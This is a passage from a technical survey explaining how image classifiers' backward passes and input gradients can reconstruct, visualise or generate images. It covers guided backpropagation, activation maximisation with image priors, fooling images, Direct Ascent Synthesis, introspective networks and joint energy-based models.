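Multiplying the code $(0, 1)$ by the transposed weights gives the image $(0, 0, 1, 2, -1)$. The forward pass turns this image into $(-1, 6)$, and the ReLU makes it $(0, 6)$, which is six times the original code. These two steps recover the code up to scale, but applying the transpose to an arbitrary image's code wouldn't recover the image.

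Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, proved a general version. They generate an image from a code $h$ by applying the transposed weights and a ReLU and then setting a random selection of entries to zero. The theorem assumes that the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. The code must have no negative entries and at most $k$ nonzero ones, none of them dominant, and the image must have about $t$ nonzero entries, with $k < t < k^2$. Then, with high probability, some constant $b$ makes the forward pass return nearly the same code:

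$$\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)-h\|^2 \;\le\; \tilde{O}(k/t)\,\|h\|^2.$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The error is small when the image has many more active entries than the code.

The proof splits the returned value of $h_i$ into signal and noise. Each of the image's $n$ entries contributes a squared weight times $h_i$ to the signal. These contributions are never negative, so they add up to about $n h_i$. The noise comes from the other entries of the code, which are multiplied by products of unrelated weights. These terms have random signs, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{nm}$ for a code of length $m$. In a purely linear network, the signal dominates the noise only if $n$ is much larger than $m$, say by a factor of ten. The ReLU relaxes this requirement because, with a slightly negative $b$, it removes small errors wherever the code had a zero, just as it removed the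 $-1$ above.

For two layers, Arora and colleagues could bound the error only on average, and for three they needed stricter limits on the number of active units. In experiments, the round trip worked for up to six layers. These results are for fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

"Reversible" has a narrow meaning here, because the theorem starts and ends with a code, and the paper explicitly abandons the goal of reconstructing the original input. The theorem also holds for an untrained network, whose transposed weights would presumably produce noise. In practice, training seemed to help. A three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 produced crude, noisy versions of the photographs the codes came from.

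### From image to code and back

Gilbert and colleagues address the direction that matters for restoring a photograph, and they do it for convolutions. They assume that the input to a layer is itself a sum of a few filter copies, $x = W^{\top}z$, where the hidden code $z$ uses each filter in at most one place and has $k$ nonzero entries. They also assume that the transpose roughly preserves the length of such codes:

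$$(1-\delta_k)\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|W^{\top}z\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_k)\|z\|^2.$$

Random Gaussian filters meet this condition with high probability if they are large enough. The forward pass and max-pooling then recover an approximate code, and the transpose turns it into an approximate image $\hat{x}$ with

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\le\; \frac{5\,\delta_{2k}}{1-\delta_k}\sqrt{\frac{1+\delta_{2k}}{1-\delta_{2k}}}\;\|x\|.$$

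Here $\delta_{2k}$ is the same constant for sums of two codes. If both constants are 0.05, the error is at most 28% of the image's length. At 0.15 the bound exceeds 100%, the error of a blank image, so the theorem is only useful for weights very close to the ideal.

The researchers tested the idea on VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier with 16 layers of weights. In one deep layer, the transposed filters changed the lengths of sampled codes by only about 5%. But the bound depends on the worst possible code, and a sample contains mostly typical ones. When the researchers passed real activations through a layer and back, the transpose kept some information but lost a lot. The error was between 90% and 105% of the activations' length, compared with 141% for random numbers of the same overall size.

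The pictures in the paper look better than you would expect from these figures, because a separately trained decoder network turned the restored activations into images, using the stored pooling positions as well. At the fourth pooling stage, the image error was 38% with restored activations and 44% with random ones, so the image quality depended mostly on the decoder and the pooling positions.

### How random are trained weights?

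Arora's group checked their assumption on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. In its second fully connected layer, the weights fit a Gaussian curve and the singular values were distributed almost like those of a random matrix. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same layer in a later release of the network, where the layer's spectrum had far too many large values for a random matrix.

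*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) partly reconciles these results. It found that most singular values still look random after training, while the learned information sits in a few large ones. The transpose exaggerates the directions associated with those large values, which hurts image restoration but might help show what the network learned.

Convolutional filters also depart from the ideal. Gilbert and colleagues measured the largest overlap between any two filters in each layer of VGG-16, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.94 in the first layer. In the deepest layer it was 0.41, compared with 0.07 for random filters of the same size.

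Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi report the most thorough measurements in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). For each convolutional layer in nine trained ImageNet classifiers, they fitted the linear decoder that best restored the layer's input patches from its output. A transpose is also a linear decoder, so it could hardly recover more. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last for seven of the nine networks. The best predictor of recovery was how strongly a layer compressed the variation in its input.

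In 10 of 13 models, including four trained on smaller images, the trained weights preserved less of the image on average than random weights did, although the differences were mostly small. Copying only the trained singular values onto random weights lowered recovery in all 13 models.

These figures describe one layer at a time, and a layer can preserve its own input perfectly even after earlier layers have lost the information needed to recover the photograph. The last layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 98%, against 75% for one trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Random weights in that layer showed the same gap, so it came from simpler inputs to the layer, not better filters. A one-class model might well score high for the same reason.

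### Why some backward pictures look so sharp

Deconvnets and guided backpropagation produce sharp pictures despite this loss. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the pictures are sharp because they partly restore the input photograph, and that they have little to do with the class score.

The argument starts with one image patch $y$, random filters $w_i$ and backward signals $v_i$ arriving from the layer above. At this patch the two methods compute

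$$\text{gradient: } \sum_i v_i\,[w_i\!\cdot\! y>0]\,w_i, \qquad \text{guided: } \sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,[w_i\!\cdot\! y>0]\,w_i.$$

The ReLU mask keeps only filters that have a positive dot product with the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel on average, so their unweighted average points in the patch's direction. The gradient weights these filters by signals that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, and the resulting positively weighted average reproduces the patch. Putting the patches back in place restores the image, whichever class the backward pass started from.

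For example, let the patch be $(2, 0)$ and the four filters be $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Only the first two are active. If their backward signals are both $1$, the weighted sum of the filters equals the patch, $(2, 0)$. If the second signal is $-1$, the gradient is $(0, 2)$, at right angles to the patch, while guided backpropagation returns $(1, 1)$, which still points partly in the patch's direction.

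The averaging needs many filters relative to the filter size. For three-by-three colour filters, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Convolutional filters are small, so real networks come near this number. In a fully connected network, each "filter" covers the whole image. Even 70,000 hidden units restored a 64 by 64 pixel picture less well than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

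A deconvnet ignores the ReLU mask, so without max-pooling it should produce noise. With max-pooling it can recover an image, because the stored positions of the maxima usually belong to active units and so act as a rough mask. When Nie and colleagues gave a random three-layer network a photograph of a tabby cat, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture. After they added a pooling layer, the deconvnet did too.

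Trained filters no longer point equally in all directions. The early ones mostly detect edges, and flat patches activate few of them, so the image is only partly restored and its background fades. When the team kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised its fully connected layers, which determine the class, the guided backpropagation image barely changed.

Two further experiments tested whether the pictures depend on the network's decision. Across 10,000 images, the team compared pictures computed for two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed far more between classes than the guided and deconvnet pictures did. The team then altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient changed considerably, but the guided and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same, although a picture that explained the label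 should have changed with it.

The plain gradient does better on this test, but passing doesn't prove much, because the gradient also varied strongly between classes in the random network, which had learned nothing. *When Explanations Lie* (2019), a study of why many modified backward rules fail to explain decisions, also finds that gradient-based methods don't have the specific fault it identifies, but allows that they may have others.

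Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the theorem to more kinds of random weights and more backward rules, but they draw the more favorable conclusion that the pictures show the input information the model uses. With a trained VGG-16, a bird's edges remain in the picture and the branches behind it disappear. They also fed such pictures back into a CIFAR-10 classifier. The original prediction was more likely to be correct when the picture alone preserved the classifier's response.

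This is decent evidence that the pictures keep something useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about classes. A picture that looks the same for "bird" and "aeroplane" may show which edges reach the upper layers, but it can't show why the network classified the image as "bird".

### Restoring, producing and revealing

People use images from a backward pass for three purposes, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. *Restoring* means getting back an image that the network has processed, and the test is how closely the result matches the original. *Producing* means making a new image that the network assigns to a chosen class or code. *Revealing* means showing which features of an image determine the score, and testing it requires changing those features and measuring the score again.

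Most recent restoration methods don't rely on the transpose alone. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a separate network to rebuild images and uses their quality to measure how much information the features hold. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) use a trained generator. They note that features alone don't determine the image, so a restorer has to generate plausible details. Those details come from the generator's training data, so a clean thread in a restored photograph of a screw might reflect what screws usually look like rather than anything the one-class model detected.

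Generating an image is an easier test than recovering a particular one, because many images may be acceptable. Wang and colleagues gave their aeroplane model its extra choices because the forward pass sends many images to one code, so a backward pass must be able to send one code to many images. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that starts from the desired class probabilities, works back through each layer using singular values and invertible activation functions, then runs the resulting image forwards to check its class. An image can pass this check and still be unrecognisable to a person.

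Even an excellent reconstruction of an image may reveal nothing about the classifier's decision. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added heavy noise to the features of a VGG-19 network, then searched for an input whose features matched the noisy ones. They recovered the original photographs accurately from the lower and middle layers, even when the correlation between the noisy and true features was about 0.3. The features evidently encode the image redundantly, and the final score need not depend on most of that information.

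Shu pairs each picture with an intervention. The picture shows what a group of internal features corresponds to in the input, and the intervention tests whether those features matter by disturbing them and recording the effect on the prediction. In all 48 settings tested, disturbing groups chosen for their contribution to the prediction had a larger effect than disturbing random groups.

A one-class model has only one score, so nobody can compare its pictures across classes as Nie's team did. The panda test is easier to adapt. Someone can alter a normal image imperceptibly until the model rejects it, then check whether the backward picture changes. If the picture doesn't change, it is probably a partial copy of the input.

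## Generating images by repeatedly following the gradient

An input gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. These rates hold only near the current image, because a larger change alters the ReLU masks and therefore the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used a single backward pass to make a *saliency map*, which displays the size of the gradient at each pixel and is bright where a small change would affect the score most. Such a map can indicate where an object is, but generating an image of the object takes many steps.

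### The update rule

Input optimisation repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x_t),$$

where $s$ is the chosen score and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step takes one forward and one backward pass. To lower a score, one subtracts the gradient instead. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, note that this finds only a local maximum. The result therefore depends on the starting image.

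The five-pixel layer shows this on a small scale. If the input starts at $(1, 0, 2, 1, 1)$, only the second unit is active, and each step adds a faint copy of the filter to the right side of the input. If it starts at $(2, 1, 1, 0, 2)$, only the first unit is active, and the copies build up on the left. In both cases the score keeps rising because nothing limits the pixel values.

After $T$ steps the image is

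$$x_T = x_0 + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_x s(x_t),$$

the starting image plus a sum of gradient pictures. Im and colleagues describe this loop as a recurrent network, meaning one that applies the same weights at every step and feeds its output back in. The image serves as a "canvas" that collects the updates. They compare it with DRAW, a trained generator that also paints in steps. DRAW compares the canvas with its target pixel by pixel, whereas the loop compares their features. DRAW also learns its encoder and decoder, while the loop takes both from a fixed classifier, so nobody has trained any of its steps to make the canvas look better.

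A single backward pass from one score gives only one picture per starting image. The loop can produce more than one because each update changes the image and can change the masks, so later steps can build on earlier changes.

### High scores for noise

Simonyan and colleagues used the loop in 2013 to draw ImageNet classes such as dogs and foxes. They started from the average training image and maximised $S_c(x)-\lambda\|x\|^2$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the score from before the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall, and images that maximised the probability were less clear. The images made from the score contained recognisable parts, such as dog faces and fox ears, often scattered across the picture.

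They didn't report how confident the network was about these pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune repeated the procedure on AlexNet with small changes and continued until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. A penalty on pixel values made them clearer but lowered the confidence slightly.

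Nguyen's team also found such images without the backward pass, using evolutionary search, which makes random changes to images and keeps those with higher scores. Changing individual pixels produced images that looked like television static. For 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, AlexNet assigned one of these images to the class with at least 99% confidence. A search restricted to regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%. The classifier itself gives high scores to meaningless images, so computing the gradient better wouldn't fix the problem.

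They then retrained the networks with these "fooling images" as an extra class, which resembles outlier exposure. On handwritten digits, the search still found new ones at 99.99% confidence after fifteen rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same drawing method as fooling images, so it had partly learned to detect the method.

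Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single gradient step can be enough to make a classifier assign noise to a chosen class. They gave a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier 1,000 images of random noise, and it assigned 93% of them to some class with more than 50% confidence. Almost half of these mistakes were "frog", and none were "truck" or "airplane". When they added one gradient step towards a chosen class, the classifier chose that class every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. The average over all ten classes was 75.3%. The images still looked like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the structure in the earlier fooling images came from the search method and wasn't needed to fool the classifier.

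In a similar test on handwritten digits, a radial basis function network rejected all the random noise. Its score falls with distance from stored points in pixel space. Deep SVDD also measures distance from a point, but in feature space, after several nearly linear layers, so it may not have the same protection.

### Why the nearest solution is rarely natural

The same gradients can also be used to make a network misclassify a real photograph. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* for an image with an imperceptible change that causes such an error. These changes often caused errors in other networks too, including some trained on different images.

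Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, $w^{\top}x$. If every pixel value changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by about 10.5. If the weights are all the same size, random changes of $\pm 0.007$ would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because their effects mostly cancel. Networks built from ReLUs are linear over small regions, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents this sensitivity to small changes as typical of convolutional networks.

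A small step along the gradient raises a linear score more than any other step of the same length. It can change every pixel at once, whether or not the result looks like anything recognizable. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the gradient in real networks often has large components in fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which are weak in natural images.

Requiring a particular score does little to narrow the choice of image. One score is one condition on 150,528 numbers, which generally leaves 150,527 directions in which the image can change without changing the score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier learns $p(y\,|\,x)$, the probability of a label given an image, and that nothing in its training requires it to learn $p(x)$, how likely the image itself is. The region it assigns to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy.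 A one-class model is supposed to learn something like $p(x)$, but fixing its single score constrains the image just as little.

### Image priors, from weak to strong

An image prior steers the optimisation towards natural-looking images. The weakest kind is a penalty $R$ that lowers the score of unnatural ones:

$$\max_x\; s(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values. Another common choice is to penalise *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine noise. Blurring the canvas between steps has a similar effect. These methods make the image smooth but don't ensure that it is meaningful.

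Random shifts impose a stricter constraint. The program moves the canvas by a few pixels before each forward pass, so an update helps only if it raises the score at many positions. As in DeepDream, patterns that rely on exact pixel alignment tend to cancel out. Zhu and Cangelosi combined shifts with random scaling and rotation over 1,000 steps and obtained spotted red-and-black shapes for "ladybug" from four networks. The picture from MobileNet, a small network, contained several ladybugs. Shifts don't prevent this kind of repetition, and repetition may even raise the score. When Nguyen's team removed repeated elements from their fooling images, the network's confidence often dropped a little.

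A stronger option is to change what the optimisation adjusts. Suppose the program computes the image from some other numbers $p$ as $x = Ap$ and takes its gradient steps in $p$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $p$ is $A^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the input gradient. The image therefore moves by

$$\eta\,A A^{\top} g$$

instead of $\eta g$, and the choice of $A$ determines which patterns grow fastest.

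For example, a row of four pixels can be written as the sum of a row of four numbers, a row of two numbers that each cover two pixels, and one number that covers all four. The table shows how far each pixel moves, relative to an ordinary gradient step, for three gradients of equal length.

| Input gradient | From the four numbers | From the two | From the one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
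| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uniform brightening progresses seven times as fast as the alternating pattern. The four separate numbers can still produce any row of pixels, but broad shapes appear long before fine noise, so the image also depends on when the program stops.

Zhu and Cangelosi adjust the image's Fourier components, the waves that add up to it, and say this suppresses noise. A Fourier transform alone shouldn't help, by the calculation above, because it only rotates the coordinates. $AA^{\top}$ is then a multiple of the identity, so a plain gradient step keeps its direction. The improvement presumably comes from the random transformations or from giving low frequencies extra weight.

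The strongest prior is a trained generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimised the generator's code $y$ instead of the pixels:

$$\max_y\; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|.$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the unit under study. As in GAN training, the backward pass continues from the pixels into the generator, but the update changes only the code. The generator had nine layers of transposed convolutions and had already been trained to reconstruct photographs from the features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The program also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce, which improved the pictures substantially.

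The results looked almost like photographs. They were best when the classifier was CaffeNet, and were worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's. Such a strong prior can also add content that does not come from the classifier, although the generator did draw cut-up objects for classes whose training images the team had cut into quarters and shuffled. The team found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was.

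### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generate detailed, recognisable scenes without a trained generator. Their classifier is CLIP, which maps images and text to lists of numbers and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) explains how to generate an image with CLIP by fixing the text, replacing the photograph with a blank canvas, and backpropagating through the frozen image encoder to make the canvas match the text.

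On its own, this produces noise. Fort and Whitaker therefore build the image from components at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r$ by $r$ colour image, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh keeps the pixel values within the displayable range. All the components change at every step, but coarse patterns develop earlier than fine ones for the reason given in the table.

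The score is the cosine similarity between the 512 numbers CLIP computes for the image and the 512 it computes for the text. The program takes 100 steps. At each step, it makes 32 copies of the canvas, adds random noise to them, shifts them randomly by up to 56 pixels, and averages the gradients from three CLIP models. One picture therefore takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, but these run in batches and finish within seconds on a single graphics processor. Extra prompts improve the results. For example, giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight stops pictures that just spell out the text from scoring highly.

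Fort and Whitaker compare three pictures to show what each part of the method contributes. Optimising the pixels directly gives noise. Using the random changes and three models, but no multi-resolution components, gives some structure but no coherent scene. The full method gives a natural-looking picture. They add that the method needs both the multi-resolution components and the random changes, but works with a single CLIP model. This evidence is useful, but it comes from comparing pictures by eye rather than measuring results over many prompts.

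They also measured the picture's power spectrum, which shows how strong its patterns are at each level of detail. In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so patterns twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. The generated image had the same relationship. This is only weak support, because building an image from coarse and fine components already favours such a spectrum, and blurred noise can have it too.

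Some CLIP models generated very poor images, and Fort and Whitaker found no obvious reason. Quality also varied between runs and prompts. A bad image is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn something.

### Two extensions from 2026

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's internal activity at one layer and optimised a grey canvas until it produced similar activity there. They did this for more than 100 concepts and asked a separate model, GPT-5, what each picture showed.

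When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in the first-layer images, though guessing among four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to recognise many of the images GPT-5 identified, and some contained written words instead of the object. The method almost completely failed for two middle layers of Gemma but worked at those depths in another model, InternVL 3. The researchers conclude that a recognisable image demonstrates a match between text and image, but a failure may only mean that the optimisation went wrong.

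Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Score Function*, remove the target altogether. Their method starts from noise and makes two randomly altered copies of the image. It measures how much the model's features for the copies differ, then computes how training would adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce the difference. It changes the image so that this adjustment, $-g$, points in the same direction as the weights themselves, by minimising

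$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\frac{g_\ell}{\|g_\ell\|_1} + \frac{\theta_\ell}{\|\theta_\ell\|_1}\right\|_1$$

over selected layers $\ell$. The reasoning is that trained weights are largely the sum of many past adjustments. An image that would push them further in the same direction should resemble the training data. The argument is loose, since the original training usually minimised a different error, and Lee and colleagues present the weights as a stand-in for the missing data, not an exact replacement.

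The method produced images of single objects from a ResNet classifier and whole scenes from DETR, an object detector. It also worked on DINOv2, a network trained without labels. For "analog clock", the ResNet images repeatedly showed ten past ten, presumably because product photographs do. The images can also help compress a network to lower numerical precision, which requires sample inputs to set the ranges of the network's internal values. With DINOv2 at four bits, generated samples gave 58.9% accuracy on a nearest-neighbour test, against 58.0% for real photographs. So the images activate the network much as photographs do, although they may not look realistic to a person.

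This method still depends on random crops, noise and colour changes, with optional smoothing. Each step also takes more computation than in ordinary input optimisation, because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

### Generation without a stack of transposed convolutions

All three CLIP models in Fort and Whitaker's main experiments were *vision transformers*. These cut the image into square patches, here 32 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Later layers exchange information between the 49 patches through *attention*, which computes from the image how much each patch should affect the others. Cutting and encoding the patches amounts to one convolution with a stride of 32, so the backward pass ends in one transposed convolution, whose output patches don't overlap. The earlier steps of the backward pass don't resemble the layers of a DCGAN generator.

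Generating images by gradient therefore does not require a deep stack of transposed convolutions. A GAN generator uses that stack to build the picture from coarse to fine, whereas Direct Ascent Synthesis does this with multi-resolution components outside the classifier, and the backward pass only has to compute which changes raise the score. Fort and Whitaker report that models other than vision transformers work about as well.

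The architecture may still affect the style of the images. In Zhu and Cangelosi's experiments, convolutional networks produced objects with clearer outlines, while a vision transformer produced more diffuse images.

So the resemblance between a convolutional one-class model's backward pass and a generator is a poor reason to expect good pictures. Their quality probably depends more on what the model has learned, the prior, and whether training made the score stable under small changes. CLIP is trained to distinguish images by anything a caption might mention, but Deep SVDD learns to ignore such differences among normal images, so its gradient may contain little of the detail needed to draw a normal image.

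## Training a classifier so that its gradient produces realistic images

An image prior constrains the image without changing the classifier's weights. The other option is to train the classifier so that following its input gradient leads to realistic images with little help from a prior. Probability theory explains why this might work.

### What the log-odds contain

Suppose a classifier has to tell real images from images drawn from a known reference distribution, such as random noise, and sees equal numbers of each. Let $p^+(x)$ be the density of real images, which is high where real images are common, and let $p^-(x)$ be the density of the reference. Bayes' rule gives

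$$p^+(x) = \frac{p(\text{real}\,|\,x)}{p(\text{reference}\,|\,x)}\;p^-(x).$$

The fraction is the odds that $x$ is real. Its logarithm, the *log-odds* $f(x)$, is therefore

$$f(x) = \log p^+(x) - \log p^-(x).$$

A classifier that gives the correct probability for every possible image has learned the density of real images, since the reference density is already known. If the reference density is flat, its gradient is zero, so changing an image to raise the log-odds makes it more probable under the density of real images.

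If the reference isn't flat, the gradient of the log-odds also points away from it. In a one-dimensional example, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the reference follows one with mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds are then $3x - 4.5$. Their slope is 3 everywhere, so gradient ascent from 0 passes through the real data and never stops. Adding the slope of the reference's log density, $-x$, gives $3 - x$, which is zero at 3, where the real data are densest.

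Plain climbing has another drawback, which is that it ends at a peak and so returns only the most probable image nearby. *Langevin sampling* adds random noise $\eta$ to every step:

$$\Delta x = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\nabla_x \log p^+(x) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon).$$

If the steps are small enough and there are enough of them, the results spread out in proportion to the density. In the example, they would scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, as the real data do.

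The classifier must give the correct probability for every image, which is difficult to achieve. Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, point out that the reference images must cover the whole space well, especially the region close to the real images. Noise doesn't cover the space this way, so a network can separate faces from television static just by checking whether neighbouring pixels match. Its log-odds may then rise for any smooth image.

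### Introspective networks

Tu's group at the University of California San Diego dealt with this by replacing the noise, round by round, with images from the classifier's own gradient. Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Generative Modeling*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a set of negatives from Gaussian noise.
2. Train a convolutional classifier to tell them from the training images.
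3. Change the negatives along the gradient of the log-odds until the classifier accepts them as real.
4. Add the changed images to the negatives, retrain the classifier and go back to step 3.

Each round uses the previous round's images as its reference, so the density of generated images after round $t$ is

$$p_t(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,e^{f_t(x)}\,p_{t-1}(x),$$

where $Z_t$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. As the negatives improve, the classifier has to find subtler differences. When the group trained a model on a picture of tree bark, early rounds produced a rough scaffold and later ones refined it.

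A theorem from Tu's earlier work shows that the gap between $p_t$ and the real density never grows from one round to the next. Jin and colleagues add the condition that each new classifier must improve on the last. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap closes.

In practice, the program climbs $f_t$ alone. It omits the formula's reference term, and usually the noise too, because noise made little difference to the images. It stops as soon as the classifier accepts an image, which presumably prevents the kind of overshoot in the one-number example.

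Introspective networks are the most direct case of a one-class model that generates images, because their only real data come from one class, such as faces or a single texture. They make their own negatives, as DROCC does for anomaly detection, so they don't need the unrelated photographs that outlier exposure requires. Lazarow and colleagues tested theirs on textures, faces and house numbers, but not on anomaly detection. The last classifier alone would probably make a poor detector, because successful training leaves it unable to tell its own images from real ones. The density estimate comes from the sum of the log-odds from all the rounds.

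Computing that sum takes a lot of computation because a model contains 60 to 200 classifiers, and each new image starts as noise and has to pass through them in order. The classifiers used the layer design of the DCGAN discriminator, so the backward pass at each step ran a stack of transposed convolutions much like a DCGAN generator's. Generating a 64 by 64 pixel image takes one or two seconds. A version with a single classifier produced worse images than either the full sequence or a GAN.

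### Two networks with the same architecture

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks*, reduced the sequence to one good classifier by borrowing a loss from a type of GAN, the Wasserstein GAN. The classifier's raw output $f$ should be high for real images $x^+$ and low for generated ones $x^-$, so training minimises the average of

$$f(x^-) - f(x^+) + 10\,\big(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\| - 1\big)^2,$$

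where $\hat x$ is a random blend of a real and a generated image. The last term acts on the input gradient itself. It keeps the gradient's length close to one in the region between the negatives and the real data, which is where the climb takes place.

Researchers usually evaluate such images with the *Inception score*, which is high when a separate trained classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. On CIFAR-10, the earlier introspective method scored 3.04 with its full sequence of classifiers and 1.95 with one. The new method scored 4.62 with one classifier and 5.58 with five. Real photographs scored 11.95, a DCGAN 6.16, and WGAN-GP, the best GAN in the comparison, 7.86. On faces, Lee and colleagues judged the images from one classifier trained with the new method to be better than those from twelve trained with the earlier method.

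Their most informative experiment compares two networks with the same ResNet architecture, both trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. One was the discriminator of a WGAN-GP, and the other was an introspective classifier. The team ran the introspective sampling procedure on both, following each network's input gradient to raise its score. This produced face-like images with the introspective classifier but not with the discriminator, even though the discriminator classified its own images as real.

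So a convolutional architecture doesn't make a classifier into a generator, even if its backward pass has the right shape. The loss doesn't explain the difference either, since WGAN-GP trains its discriminator with the same kind of loss. The two networks differed in the source of their negatives. The discriminator had learned to reject images from a separate generator, and had probably never received the images that its own gradient leads to. The introspective classifier had received those images in every round and learned to reject the bad ones. The evidence is sample pictures from one dataset, with no scores, but the density argument does predict this contrast.

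The same training also made classifiers harder to fool. Lee and colleagues attacked handwritten-digit classifiers with a single gradient step, which is a weak attack. It caused errors on 32.4% of the images with an ordinary four-layer network and on 8.0% with an introspectively trained one, although the training had used no adversarial examples as such. It makes sense that the training helped, because images that a network's own gradient has pushed over the decision boundary are close to adversarial examples.

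### Joint energy-based models

A classifier with many classes can also hold a density, without any reference distribution. Adding the same amount to all of its raw class scores, called *logits*, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5 and 1 give the first class a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 15 and 11. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use this spare degree of freedom to represent how probable the image itself is:

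$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f_y(x)},$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$ and $Z$ is an unknown constant. An image with logits 15 and 11 is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as one with logits 5 and 1.

Ordinary classifier training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so the density that the formula computes from them has not been fitted to the data. The training also leaves each logit's gradient undetermined, because adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits changes each gradient by $\nabla g$ without changing any classification. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

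Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the density as well. Their *joint energy-based model* (JEM) adds a term to the normal classification loss that raises $\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$ for real images and lowers it for images sampled from the model. Each update draws these samples with 20 Langevin steps, usually starting from earlier samples and occasionally from fresh noise. The noise added at each step is more than a hundred times smaller than the Langevin formula requires for that step size, so the sampling is close to plain gradient ascent. They acknowledge that choosing the step size and noise separately biases the samples but speeds up training.

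On CIFAR-10, the model classified 92.9% of test images correctly, against 95.8% for a comparable ordinary classifier. Its Inception score was 8.76, slightly better than the 8.59 of SNGAN, a GAN of the time. Its *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, was worse, at 38.4 against SNGAN's 25.5 (lower is better). These scores somewhat overstate the model's quality, because Grathwohl and colleagues kept only the tenth of the samples that the model classified most confidently. Training also regularly diverged, and they had to restart it with other settings.

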